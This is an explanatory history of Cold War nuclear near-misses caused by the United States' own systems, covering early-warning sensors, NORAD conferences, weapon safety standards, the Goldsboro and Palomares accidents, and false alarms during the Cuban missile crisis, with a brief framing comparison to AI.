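# Cold War nuclear near-misses caused by a nation's own command and control systems, and the comparison with AI

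## How the United States watched for a missile attack and prepared to respond

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons and kept some of them ready to fire at short notice. Both governments planned for a deliberate attack by an enemy, but their own forces were also a danger. A bomber could crash with its weapons aboard, a crew could break a safety rule, or a warning computer could report missiles that nobody had launched. Own-system risk is the chance that a state's or company's own systems will cause a catastrophe without a rival having decided to attack. The term covers companies because writers on artificial intelligence now compare those Cold War forces with the AI systems that states and companies build out of fear of their rivals.

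Much of the evidence about own-system risk consists of near-misses, which are events that did not lead to catastrophe but could have if some further condition had been different. Identifying a near-miss therefore requires judging which conditions could plausibly have been different. For the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980, which reported attacks that were not happening, the political scientist Scott Sagan proposed a Soviet missile test at the same hour or a political crisis that had already put officers on edge (summarised in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false warnings were. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated them, denied in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the country had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. Auditors from Congress's General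 Accounting Office (GAO) testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Judging between these views requires knowing what had to happen between a warning appearing on a screen and an order to fire.

### Two kinds of sensor

Command and control is the people, procedures, computers and communications through which a government warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. In 1979 and 1980, the first American warning of a missile attack would have come from three infrared satellites. Each orbited once a day at about 21,000 nautical miles, so it stayed above the same part of the Earth and could monitor most of a hemisphere. The satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, which the system compared with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches. According to *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard,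 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, the satellites mattered most because they covered the launch areas, while radars on the ground covered only the approaches.

The radars came next. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) used stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, with a range of about 3,000 miles, to detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the long-range missiles that the Soviet Union would launch from land. Two newer radars named Pave Paws, in Massachusetts and California, scanned the oceans for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico, and a station in North Dakota could detect ICBMs in the last phase of their flight.

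The Defense Department required data from two different parts of this network, one to detect an attack and one to confirm it, an arrangement known as "dual phenomenology". Satellites sense heat, and other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a launch. Radars track solid objects and are prone to different errors. In 1960, the new BMEWS station in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same moment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by a serving Air Force officer, explained that no significant action followed until a second source had verified the satellites' report, unless the early evidence from a single source was substantial.

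Designers also had to decide how sensitive to make each sensor. Making a satellite's detection system more sensitive reduced the chance of missing a real missile but increased the number of false reports. Hart and Goldwater described balancing the two as a continuing problem. The Air Force leaned towards sensitivity, and as a result officers had to examine and dismiss thousands of indications.

Requiring two sensors to agree makes a warning more credible, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 of every 100 real attacks but gives a false warning on 1 day in 100. When that sensor gives a warning, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a second sensor with the same figures, whose errors are independent of the first's, and officers act only when both give a warning.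 Joint false warnings occur on 1 day in 10,000, and about 1 joint warning in 11 is genuine. The pair detects about 98 of every 100 real attacks instead of 99, and officers have to wait for the slower sensor.

All of that gain depends on the errors being independent. When one fault disables or misleads several safeguards that people had thought independent, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and the multiplication is no longer valid.

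### NORAD's computers and the four command posts

The sensors sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that collects and assesses warnings of air and missile attack. Its command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computer system there, known as 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). One segment of the system processed missile warnings for display, another tracked satellites, and a third handled communications by formatting messages from the sensors and routing them onwards. GAO considered the communications segment the most critical because all traffic passed through it. That segment had two computers, one handling live data and the other running as a backup.

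Three more command posts received warning information. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had its post at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon served the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An alternate centre under a mountain at Fort Ritchie in Maryland could take over from the Pentagon.

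The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, the sensors meant for detecting submarine missiles, sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of those data, so a duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon could compare two separate displays of an SLBM attack. All the other sensors, including BMEWS, sent their data only to NORAD, which analysed them and passed on the results. An officer at SAC who saw a display of ICBMs detected by BMEWS therefore had no direct BMEWS feed to check it against.

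NORAD tested the lines to the other posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. As long as the zeros arrived, everyone knew the circuit was working.

Errors could also enter here, after the sensors had worked correctly. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. Having two kinds of sensor doesn't by itself stop these errors, because someone still has to notice that the processed display and the direct one disagree.

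Responsibility was also divided between NORAD, which decided whether an attack was under way, and SAC and the national command centres, which handled the response. The senators asked a number of people whether one commander should do both jobs. Nobody was in favour, because both jobs would fall in the same few minutes of extreme pressure and call for different judgements. The senators admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

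### Three levels of conference

When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the four posts conferred. The lowest level was the missile display conference, in which the duty officers at each post evaluated the sensor data. Accounts differ on who opened it. Hamre and colleagues say NORAD did, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Pentagon centre did. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat to North America. These conferences were routine, and most did not involve a threatening launch.

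If the commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in people senior to the duty officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to establish what the threat was, and could begin directing steps to help the forces survive an attack. Only a handful of these conferences took place in 1979 and 1980.

A threat assessment conference in March 1980 dealt with a real launch. Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, told him in the memorandum *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that launches from that site were not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, the range of places where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and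 the Pentagon centre convened the conference. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, and the officers had to determine where that one was going.

The third level, the missile attack conference, would bring in all the senior leaders, including the President. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

### Flight times and protective steps

An ICBM would take about 30 minutes from launch to impact. An SLBM would take 15 or less, and possibly much less against a coastal target such as Washington. According to the National Security Archive, the satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack and BMEWS about 15. Waiting for the radar to confirm a satellite warning could therefore use up 10 to 15 minutes. Officers then had to reach the President, who needed time to decide and to have his orders sent. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President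 Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by his former staff member Robert Gates. SLBMs could also destroy many of the radars and command posts before the ICBMs arrived.

American planners thought a surprise attack in peacetime was unlikely, but they prepared for one, which is why some steps came so early. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack, and did not have to wait for the conferences. Crews then went to their aircraft and started the engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded that when false data appeared on 6 June 1980, some SAC crews started their engines although the episode did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

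Other steps protected the commanders. A Boeing 747 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, stood ready as a flying command post from which the President could direct the forces if the fixed centres were destroyed. The Pacific Command also had a flying post, and SAC kept one in the air over the central United States at all times.

Officers could reverse any of these steps. Crews could shut down engines and return to barracks, and a command aircraft could land. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent to alert the bombers early because the aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape an attack. They stressed that senior leaders would have to take many further steps before the bombers flew a nuclear mission. But a reversible step may still alarm the other side. After the June 1980 warnings, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers, seeing the American alert in their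 own data, might respond in kind and start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### The order to use weapons

Only the President could order the use of nuclear weapons. A duty officer's alert or a conference of generals could not replace his order. The order would be sent as an emergency action message, a short coded instruction that the forces would check before obeying.

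Launch under attack made this separation harder to maintain. It means firing one's missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy them. ("Launch on warning", which the Congressional Research Service (1981) listed as a separate term, usually meant firing on thinner evidence.) Bombers had always relied on warning to survive, while land-based missiles sat in hardened silos that planners believed could withstand an attack. That belief weakened as Soviet missiles became more accurate, and by the late 1970s American war plans included launch under attack as an option. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that unambiguous warning would then become as critical for the land-based missiles as it already was for the bombers. But a missile launched on a false warning cannot be recalled, as a bomber can. Hamre and colleagues also expected missile submarines at sea to remain safe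 for another decade or so, which weakens the argument that the United States had to fire its silo-based missiles early or lose the power to retaliate.

These arrangements had to ensure that nuclear weapons would always work when the President ordered their use and never work otherwise. Students of command and control call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. Coded orders served both requirements fairly well. The forces stood ready to execute any message that met the rigid specifications, so a genuine order would go through without debate, and the code let the officer who controlled the weapons verify the sender's authority. But because only one person held that authority, if an attack killed him, nobody could lawfully give the order until officials had identified and located a successor.

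A permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since the lock might jam or its code might not arrive when a real order came. Measures on the "always" side carry the opposite risk. Loaded bombers with crews close by can take off within minutes of a warning, but keeping them ready every day creates more chances for an accident.

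## 1950 to 1968: fear of surprise attack, bombers on alert and the first accidents

SAC accepted these extra chances of an accident because its planners feared a surprise Soviet strike more. In the 1950s its bombers stood on a few dozen airfields, and such a strike might have destroyed most of them before anyone could order retaliation. A Soviet leader who expected this would have a reason to attack. SAC could remove that reason by keeping bombers in the air or ready to take off within minutes.

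### The bomber and missile gaps

Intelligence estimates made the danger look urgent. In the mid-1950s, after Soviet crews had flown new heavy bombers over Moscow, American agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 or more of them by about 1960, but it built fewer than 200. The agencies also overestimated Soviet missile numbers after a Soviet rocket put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in October 1957. A National Intelligence Estimate of early 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though historians usually put the real number at four.

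In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) complained that Western defence policy had almost returned to its pre-Sputnik assumptions. He argued that a country deters attack only with the forces it would still have after being hit, however many it owned beforehand. That reasoning holds whatever the size of the enemy's force, but its urgency depended on the estimates of that size, because four launchers could not have destroyed dozens of airfields.

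### Bombers on alert

SAC first responded by keeping some of its bombers on alert on the ground. From 1957 these were fuelled and loaded with nuclear weapons, and their crews lived beside the runway. SAC aimed to have a third of the force able to take off within 15 minutes, about the warning that the BMEWS radars would give once they were working. President Kennedy raised the share to half in 1961.

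An aircraft already in the air needed no warning. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), the United States began keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air 24 hours a day in 1961 and stopped in 1968, after several accidents. The flights began in the same year that the missile gap disappeared from the intelligence estimates, and they continued for about seven years.

One argument for the policy didn't depend on the gap. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, thought there would be a "more stable balance of terror" if both sides could survive a first strike and then retaliate selectively. The flights also impressed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He later wrote that about 20 per cent of SAC's planes had been in the air around the clock during the crisis of October 1962, when SAC flew as many as 75 armed sorties a day.

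Some writers at the time saw that readiness could itself be dangerous. In December 1960 Air Force Magazine printed *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on accidents and false alarms. The same issue carried a plea for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". It proposed a force that could survive an attack, so that commanders could wait before deciding whether to retaliate. Airborne alert was consistent with that reasoning about retaliation, but it also put live weapons into aircraft that had to fly for about a day at a time and refuel in the air.

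### Weapons that were always complete

Changes in bomb design made accidents more serious. With some early models, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon during most operations. The Department of Defense (1986) explained that if the high explosive went off without the capsule, no nuclear explosion could follow. From about 1957 the services received "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material built permanently inside the explosive. These weapons also carried their own power, in new batteries that stayed inert until an electrical pulse started them. Engineers called such designs "wooden bombs" because they needed almost as little care in storage as a plank.

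William Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explained that a sealed-pit weapon contained everything it needed to explode throughout its working life, so safety now depended largely on switches. In February 1957 a board of military officers began examining 14 sealed-pit projects, and it made 18 recommendations within seven weeks. Some people at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical systems, accused the board of nit-picking and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory spent the next year working through the board's findings.

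At RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, Fred Iklé finished a study of accidental and unauthorised nuclear detonation on 15 October 1958. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, considers it a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and making wider use of sensors that would block firing unless they detected the conditions of an authorised attack. The blog Isegoria, in *Nuclear Explosion*, reprints a later recollection, evidently Iklé's, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman with access to a weapon might have set it off.

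If anything, that recollection puts the improvement too early. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group studied the warhead for the first long-range missiles. According to Stevens, it concluded that anyone who knew the circuits and had some equipment, a little time and the intent could detonate this warhead or any other the group had investigated. The group proposed relying on guards, but Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, instead added a pair of switches that would stay open until the acceleration of a missile launch closed them. The switches would also protect against mistakes. A laboratory director had once watched a technician probe a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently running a test that nobody had authorised.

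The military did not always welcome such devices. An Army officer objected that the switches might stop a missile's warhead from working when needed. When Sandia staff called them "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel (National Security Archive, 2022, citing Stevens's history).

### How often an accidental explosion would be acceptable

If no weapon could be perfectly safe, someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint military body for nuclear weapons, proposed an answer in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). A "premature" was a nuclear explosion before the intended time. The Project's analysts began with a 1955 study by an Army office, the only one they could find that might supply a logical basis for an acceptable probability.

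The Army office had listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years. It worked out the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property as each one, and plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. It inferred that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. The office allowed that rate in wartime and about a tenth of it in peacetime. The peacetime figures cover all the weapons of each size together. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that accidents happen independently.

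| Size of explosion | Accepted accidents per year, peacetime | Equivalent to one in | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years | 0.05% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years | 0.3% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years | 2% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years | 8% |
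| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years | 39% |

The rates for all but the smallest weapons add up to about a 10 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere in the arsenal each decade. The Project's analysts accepted most of the table but thought the 39 per cent figure was too high.

Later readers have sometimes mistaken these figures for the probability that a single bomb would explode. Martin Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's summary that the Army would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a hydrogen bomb exploding and a 1 in 125 chance of an atomic bomb exploding. Hellman traced the two numbers to the rows for weapons over 10 megatons and weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons.

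Hellman also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the table, assuming that the Army had set expected deaths from accidents equal to American deaths in natural disasters, about 500 a year. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would then imply 50 million deaths from one explosion of more than 10 megatons, which he found ridiculous. But Hellman, like Schlosser, assumed that the peacetime rates equaled the disaster rate. The Project's text puts them at a tenth of it, which would lower the implied toll to 5 million.

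The analysts turned a yearly rate for the arsenal into a standard for designers by multiplying it by a weapon's life, which they took to be ten years, and dividing by the number of weapons of that size. For a hypothetical stockpile of the early 1960s, this gave a goal of less than 1 in 10 million per weapon over its life, from all causes. They were more lenient with weapons ready for use, because a stricter design might make a weapon too unreliable to fight with, and a nation that wanted to be able to retaliate had to accept some risk. A ready weapon of more than 10 kilotons could have a chance of 1 in 50,000 over its life, 200 times as high.

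In an arsenal of 10,000 such weapons, each with a life of ten years, 9,000 in storage would contribute an expected 0.0009 explosions per decade. The other 1,000, kept ready, would contribute 0.02, or about a 1 in 50 chance of an explosion in a decade. If the ready share rose from a tenth to a half, the chance would rise to about 1 in 10. The analysts had assumed a tenth, and they warned that new operational concepts could upset their figures by making more weapons ready. Their ready category included weapons aboard aircraft waiting to strike and weapons in flight over friendly territory, and SAC's alert programme moved weapons into it.

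Nobody had shown that the weapons met these standards. Sandia could estimate how often components would fail at random, but the analysts guessed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidents. They admitted that little was known about human error, and most of the services' own requirements excluded it. Carl Carlson, a Sandia engineer, reviewed past accidents soon afterwards and found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no channel for reporting future accidents to Sandia. The calculations also assumed that only one weapon would explode. In 1960 scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that designed the nuclear parts, were considering whether an accident to one weapon might set off its neighbours, which they called the "popcorn" problem.

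The analysts understood that an accidental explosion might lead to war. An enemy might see the confusion as an opportunity to attack, or American officers might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a structural failure in its right wing. Two Mark 39 bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons. For weapons in that yield class, the acceptable limit in the Army study was one accidental explosion in 20,000 years.

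Two Sandia reports, written within weeks of the crash but not published almost in full until 2021, describe what happened to each bomb. In an ordinary attack, releasing the bomb pulls out pins that hold its arming mechanism still. When the aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, the pins were pulled from the first bomb, which then operated as though a crew had dropped it. Its 100-foot parachute opened, and its battery and several other devices started up. The sequence stopped at the arm/safe switch, which the crew set from the cockpit and had left on "safe". The bomb came down almost intact. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its sequence halted earlier, and the bomb broke up when it hit the ground.

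Official and later accounts disagreed about how close this accident came to a nuclear explosion. A Defense Department spokesman said both bombs were unarmed and could not explode. But McNamara said privately in 1963 that in two crashes, this one and another in Texas, only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion, according to meeting minutes quoted in Common Dreams (2014). Two decades later, he recalled that the bomb had gone through all but one of the six or seven steps to detonation (The New Atlantis, 2008). Arms Control Wonk (2011) repeated published reports that five of six safety devices had failed, but on the second bomb, the one without a parachute. Common Dreams reported that only one of four safety mechanisms had worked.

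The Sandia reports establish that the first bomb was the dangerous one and that a single switch prevented its detonation. Writers give different totals because they counted different things as safety devices. Several of the devices that "failed" had worked as designed for a bomb falling from an aircraft. They could distinguish a falling bomb from one in storage, but they could not detect whether the crew had released it or it had fallen because the aircraft was breaking up. One event got past all of them together, so they gave much less protection than their number suggests. This was close to a common-cause failure, though the devices were in working order.

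The last switch would close if a 28-volt current from the aircraft drove a small motor. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety at Sandia, argued that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have sent that current to the bomb, and that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. He was right, though a defender of the design could correctly reply that the switch had held in an accident far more violent than most. One crash cannot show how often the switch would hold in a hundred such crashes.

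Stevens's history suggests that the Mark 39 relied on one switch at least partly by choice. In 1955, Sandia's designers had argued about whether a bomb should have two such switches, one each on the low-voltage and high-voltage circuits. They never agreed, and the supervisor in charge of the Mark 39 chose the low-voltage switch alone. When an engineer on that project reported trouble with the switch before production, a vice president told him that any delay was unacceptable. The engineer and his colleagues fixed the fault in time.

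Later in 1961 the Sandia Corporation (1961) reviewed the safety of weapons held at maximum readiness, seeking to balance peacetime safety with military use. Its engineers did not treat spontaneous equipment faults as negligible. They recommended that nobody have access to a weapon alone and that coded controls prevent unauthorised use. SAC's bombers also got a second cockpit switch, mounted apart from the first, so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to drop a bomb.

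### Palomares and the official count

Airborne alert flights continued, and on 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling over Palomares in Spain. One of its four hydrogen bombs fell into the sea. The high explosive in two others went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the countryside, but there was no nuclear explosion. Another bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, and the United States then ended airborne alert.

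Missiles had accidents too, and the cleanup could be as risky as the accident. On 5 December 1964, at a silo in South Dakota, technicians checking a Minuteman ICBM repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse and set off a small rocket in the missile's nose. The section holding its 1.2-megaton warhead fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. The Air Force was ready to lift it out without outside advice, but specialists from the weapons laboratories asked it to wait because they worried that static electricity from the crane might trigger a detonation. Their report concluded that a careless recovery could have had "serious consequences".

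For years the US military has counted no more than 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents, which it calls "Broken Arrows". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser says the list contains errors and leaves out key events. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a Sandia paper by Weaver, notes that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. In the early 1960s, *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, already mentioned 50 failures short of a nuclear explosion, more than the official count.

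Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Department of Defense counted an event as an accident if it led to a nuclear explosion, the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon, an unauthorised launch that risked war, or one of a few other specified results. Officials left out, for example, a case aboard the frigate USS Luce in which a warhead came off its missile, fell eight feet and was only dented. They also withheld the locations of all the overseas accidents except Palomares and Thule. False warnings of attack do not appear on the list, however near they bring a country to war, because they involve no damage to a weapon.

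### The first false warnings

In October 1960, within weeks of starting work, the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon and passed them to NORAD. Its designers had expected it to detect objects within about 3,000 miles. The moon is about 240,000 miles away, so an echo takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, and its computer could match the echo to a recent one and report a much closer object. Officers recognised the mistake quickly. Khrushchev was in New York that week for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States seem unlikely.

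The officers had to rely on that sort of reasoning because they had no second kind of sensor. According to the National Security Archive, the United States was still preparing to deploy its infrared warning satellites at the end of the 1960s, so for most of the decade it had no independent check from space on a convincing radar error.

In the next failure, on 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost its lines to NORAD and to the radar at Thule, Greenland, at the same moment, according to later accounts. A Soviet attack on the warning sites would have had the same effect. SAC believed its lines were separate, so a fault in all of them seemed very unlikely. Crews went to their bombers and started the engines. A B-52 flying near Thule then reported that the base was still there. The lines had all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had cut them off.

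Goldstein and Miller cite a New York Times report of 20 April 1962 that probably refers to the same night. In it, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, said he had not alerted the President because he suspected a signal failure in the warning system.

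## October 1962: broken safety rules and false warnings in the Cuban missile crisis

A false warning is more dangerous when officers already expect an attack, as they did in October 1962. American aircraft had photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses formerly classified archives to describe how American crews meanwhile got round safety rules and radar operators reported a missile that did not exist. During the crisis, Kennedy seems to have learned of only one of the incidents in the book, the stray flight of a spy plane.

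### What the alert changed

American forces grade their readiness by "defence conditions", or DEFCONs, from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. On the evening of 22 October they went to DEFCON 3 worldwide, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) then moved to DEFCON 2. William Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts SAC's move within hours of Kennedy's speech, though other historians date it to 24 October. By 24 October SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to use, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment.

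The change was sharper for the interceptors, the fighters that defended the United States against Soviet bombers. Hours before Kennedy spoke, Air Defense Command sent 161 of them from 28 squadrons to 16 other airfields, so that a Soviet strike could not catch them all at home. They carried air-to-air weapons meant to destroy a bomber with a small nuclear explosion. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, by the command's own historians McMullen, Volan and colleagues, says nobody had ordered such a flight before. The director of operations in the Pacific Northwest thought the order was a mistake, because the rules allowed these flights only at a higher state of readiness and his region was still at DEFCON 5. His headquarters called Colorado Springs to check and got the same order again.

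Planners had expected the aircraft to stay at the dispersal fields for a few hours, but many stayed for weeks. At Hulman Field in Indiana, the parking area was beside a main highway. One F-106 landed there in a crosswind on a runway in poor condition. Its braking parachute failed and it ran into the barrier, causing minor damage.

Air Defense Command limited crews to one use of each cartridge that ejected a nuclear rocket from its rack. When cartridges ran short, the division in the Northwest reverted to the Air Force's basic limit of ten uses. The division also ordered crews to remove the cartridges from aircraft ferrying extra weapons, but one squadron commander objected that a pilot in trouble would then be unable to jettison his weapon.

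### Malmstrom and Vandenberg

SAC was bringing its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The Minuteman used solid fuel, so it could launch much faster than the liquid-fuelled missiles that made up most of the American ICBM force. Only a handful of Minuteman missiles were available, and Burr notes that contractors had to stay at the sites to keep them on alert. Normally, crews in two separate underground control centres had to agree before a Minuteman could launch, so that no single crew could start a war, but only one centre was ready at Malmstrom.

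The officers there got around the rule. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports that Sagan, before his book came out, told a conference that they had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. Sagan added that when investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the jerry-rigging from higher authorities.

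The officers at Malmstrom probably wanted the missiles to work if an order came, which is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. That does not show that any of them wanted to fire without orders. But the second control centre existed to stop an officer who was mistaken, disturbed or disobedient. For some days only the good sense of the people on site did that, and no other safeguard was needed because nobody tried to launch.

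Nobody broke a rule at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where SAC had ten ICBMs for test flights over the Pacific. After the alert, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. The tenth, an Atlas, was already due for a test and kept its test nose cone. Its crew launched it as planned at four in the morning on 26 October, with no further orders from political leaders in Washington.

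A Soviet officer who knew about the nine warheads might have taken the tenth missile for the first shot of an attack. Sagan found that nobody in the responsible organisations had thought this through. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), wondered whether the base commander had failed to make the connection or had wanted to send the Kremlin a message, and asked readers for evidence. The simpler explanation is that the test had already been approved and no one was responsible for cancelling such tests in a crisis. Krepon also pointed out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. That probably mattered more than any American precaution, because Soviet officers could not be alarmed by a launch they did not see.

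On the same day, the Air Force fired a Titan II test missile from Cape Canaveral in Florida. A radar in New Jersey watching for launches from Cuba picked it up, and its operators had to work out that it was heading safely over the Atlantic.

### The alarm at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. It was a large animal, "probably a bear", according to McMullen and colleagues. American planners expected saboteurs to strike before any Soviet attack, so the guard shot at the figure and raised the alarm, which rang at other bases across the region.

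Accounts differ on what happened next. Sagan told Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the klaxon instead of the sabotage alarm. The klaxon was the signal to take off because an attack had begun, and the pilots started their engines. An officer telephoned Duluth, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. The pilots had little reason to suspect a drill because they had heard that there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3. One of them, Dan Barry, recalled in 2009 "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles", according to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*.

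McMullen and colleagues, writing soon after the event, placed the confusion at Duluth. In their account, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal and started its alert aircraft towards takeoff to be safe. Officers recalled the F-106s before they left the ground, and the Air Force then changed the klaxon system at Duluth. This account mentions no wiring fault at Volk and no car on a runway. Both versions could be true, because the squadron had moved some of its aircraft to Volk on 23 October and kept others at Duluth. The evidence for the car and the wiring fault is later testimony, while the command's own records also support the false start by nuclear-armed fighters.

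### What else had to go wrong

Andrew Bennett, writing on how to assess the risk of nuclear war, thinks case studies cannot give precise estimates of past risks but can give some sense of their scale if analysts look at standing orders and at what could have happened as well as what did. Five more things would have had to happen for the Duluth alarm to end in nuclear war.

The interceptors came close to taking off, and by Sagan's account one officer's telephone call stopped them. There may have been more time to stop them than the story suggests, since the same squadron had needed 19 minutes to get all its pilots into their seats in a surprise test that August.

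For the false alarm to do harm, the pilots would have had to keep believing after takeoff that war had begun. This was unlikely, because controllers on the ground directed interceptors by radio, and those at Duluth knew that their alarm was for an intruder. But the communication lines between the controllers and the dispersal fields were often primitive, so confusion could have lasted for a while.

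A pilot would then have had to meet an aircraft and take it for a Soviet bomber. SAC had made this more likely on 23 October by sending eight B-47 bombers to Duluth, and others to airfields in the region, without telling the air defence units. The region's controllers also lacked some of the routes they needed to let SAC's bombers through safely. Even so, few bombers can have been over Wisconsin at that hour.

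The pilot would also have had to fire a nuclear weapon, and no coded lock prevented him from doing so. Lance Blyth, NORAD's command historian, wrote for the American Historical Association (2014) that the rules of engagement required crews to try to divert a Soviet or Cuban aircraft before attacking it. A pilot who thought bombs were already falling might have skipped that step.

Finally, American leaders would have had to mistake the explosion for a Soviet attack and retaliate before discovering their error. Their only evidence would have been one unexplained blast, with no radar tracks of missiles or bombers, and Kennedy was looking for a way to avoid war. General Power of SAC was less reassuring, since he reportedly believed he could send the order himself if he lost contact with the President.

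The figures below are guesses, chosen only to show how these judgements combine. Each line assumes that everything above it has happened.

| Further condition | Calmer guess | More worried guess |
|---|---|---|
| The interceptors take off | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The pilots still think war has begun | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| One meets an aircraft he takes for a Soviet bomber | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| He fires a nuclear weapon | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
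| Leaders retaliate before the mistake comes out | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| All five | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

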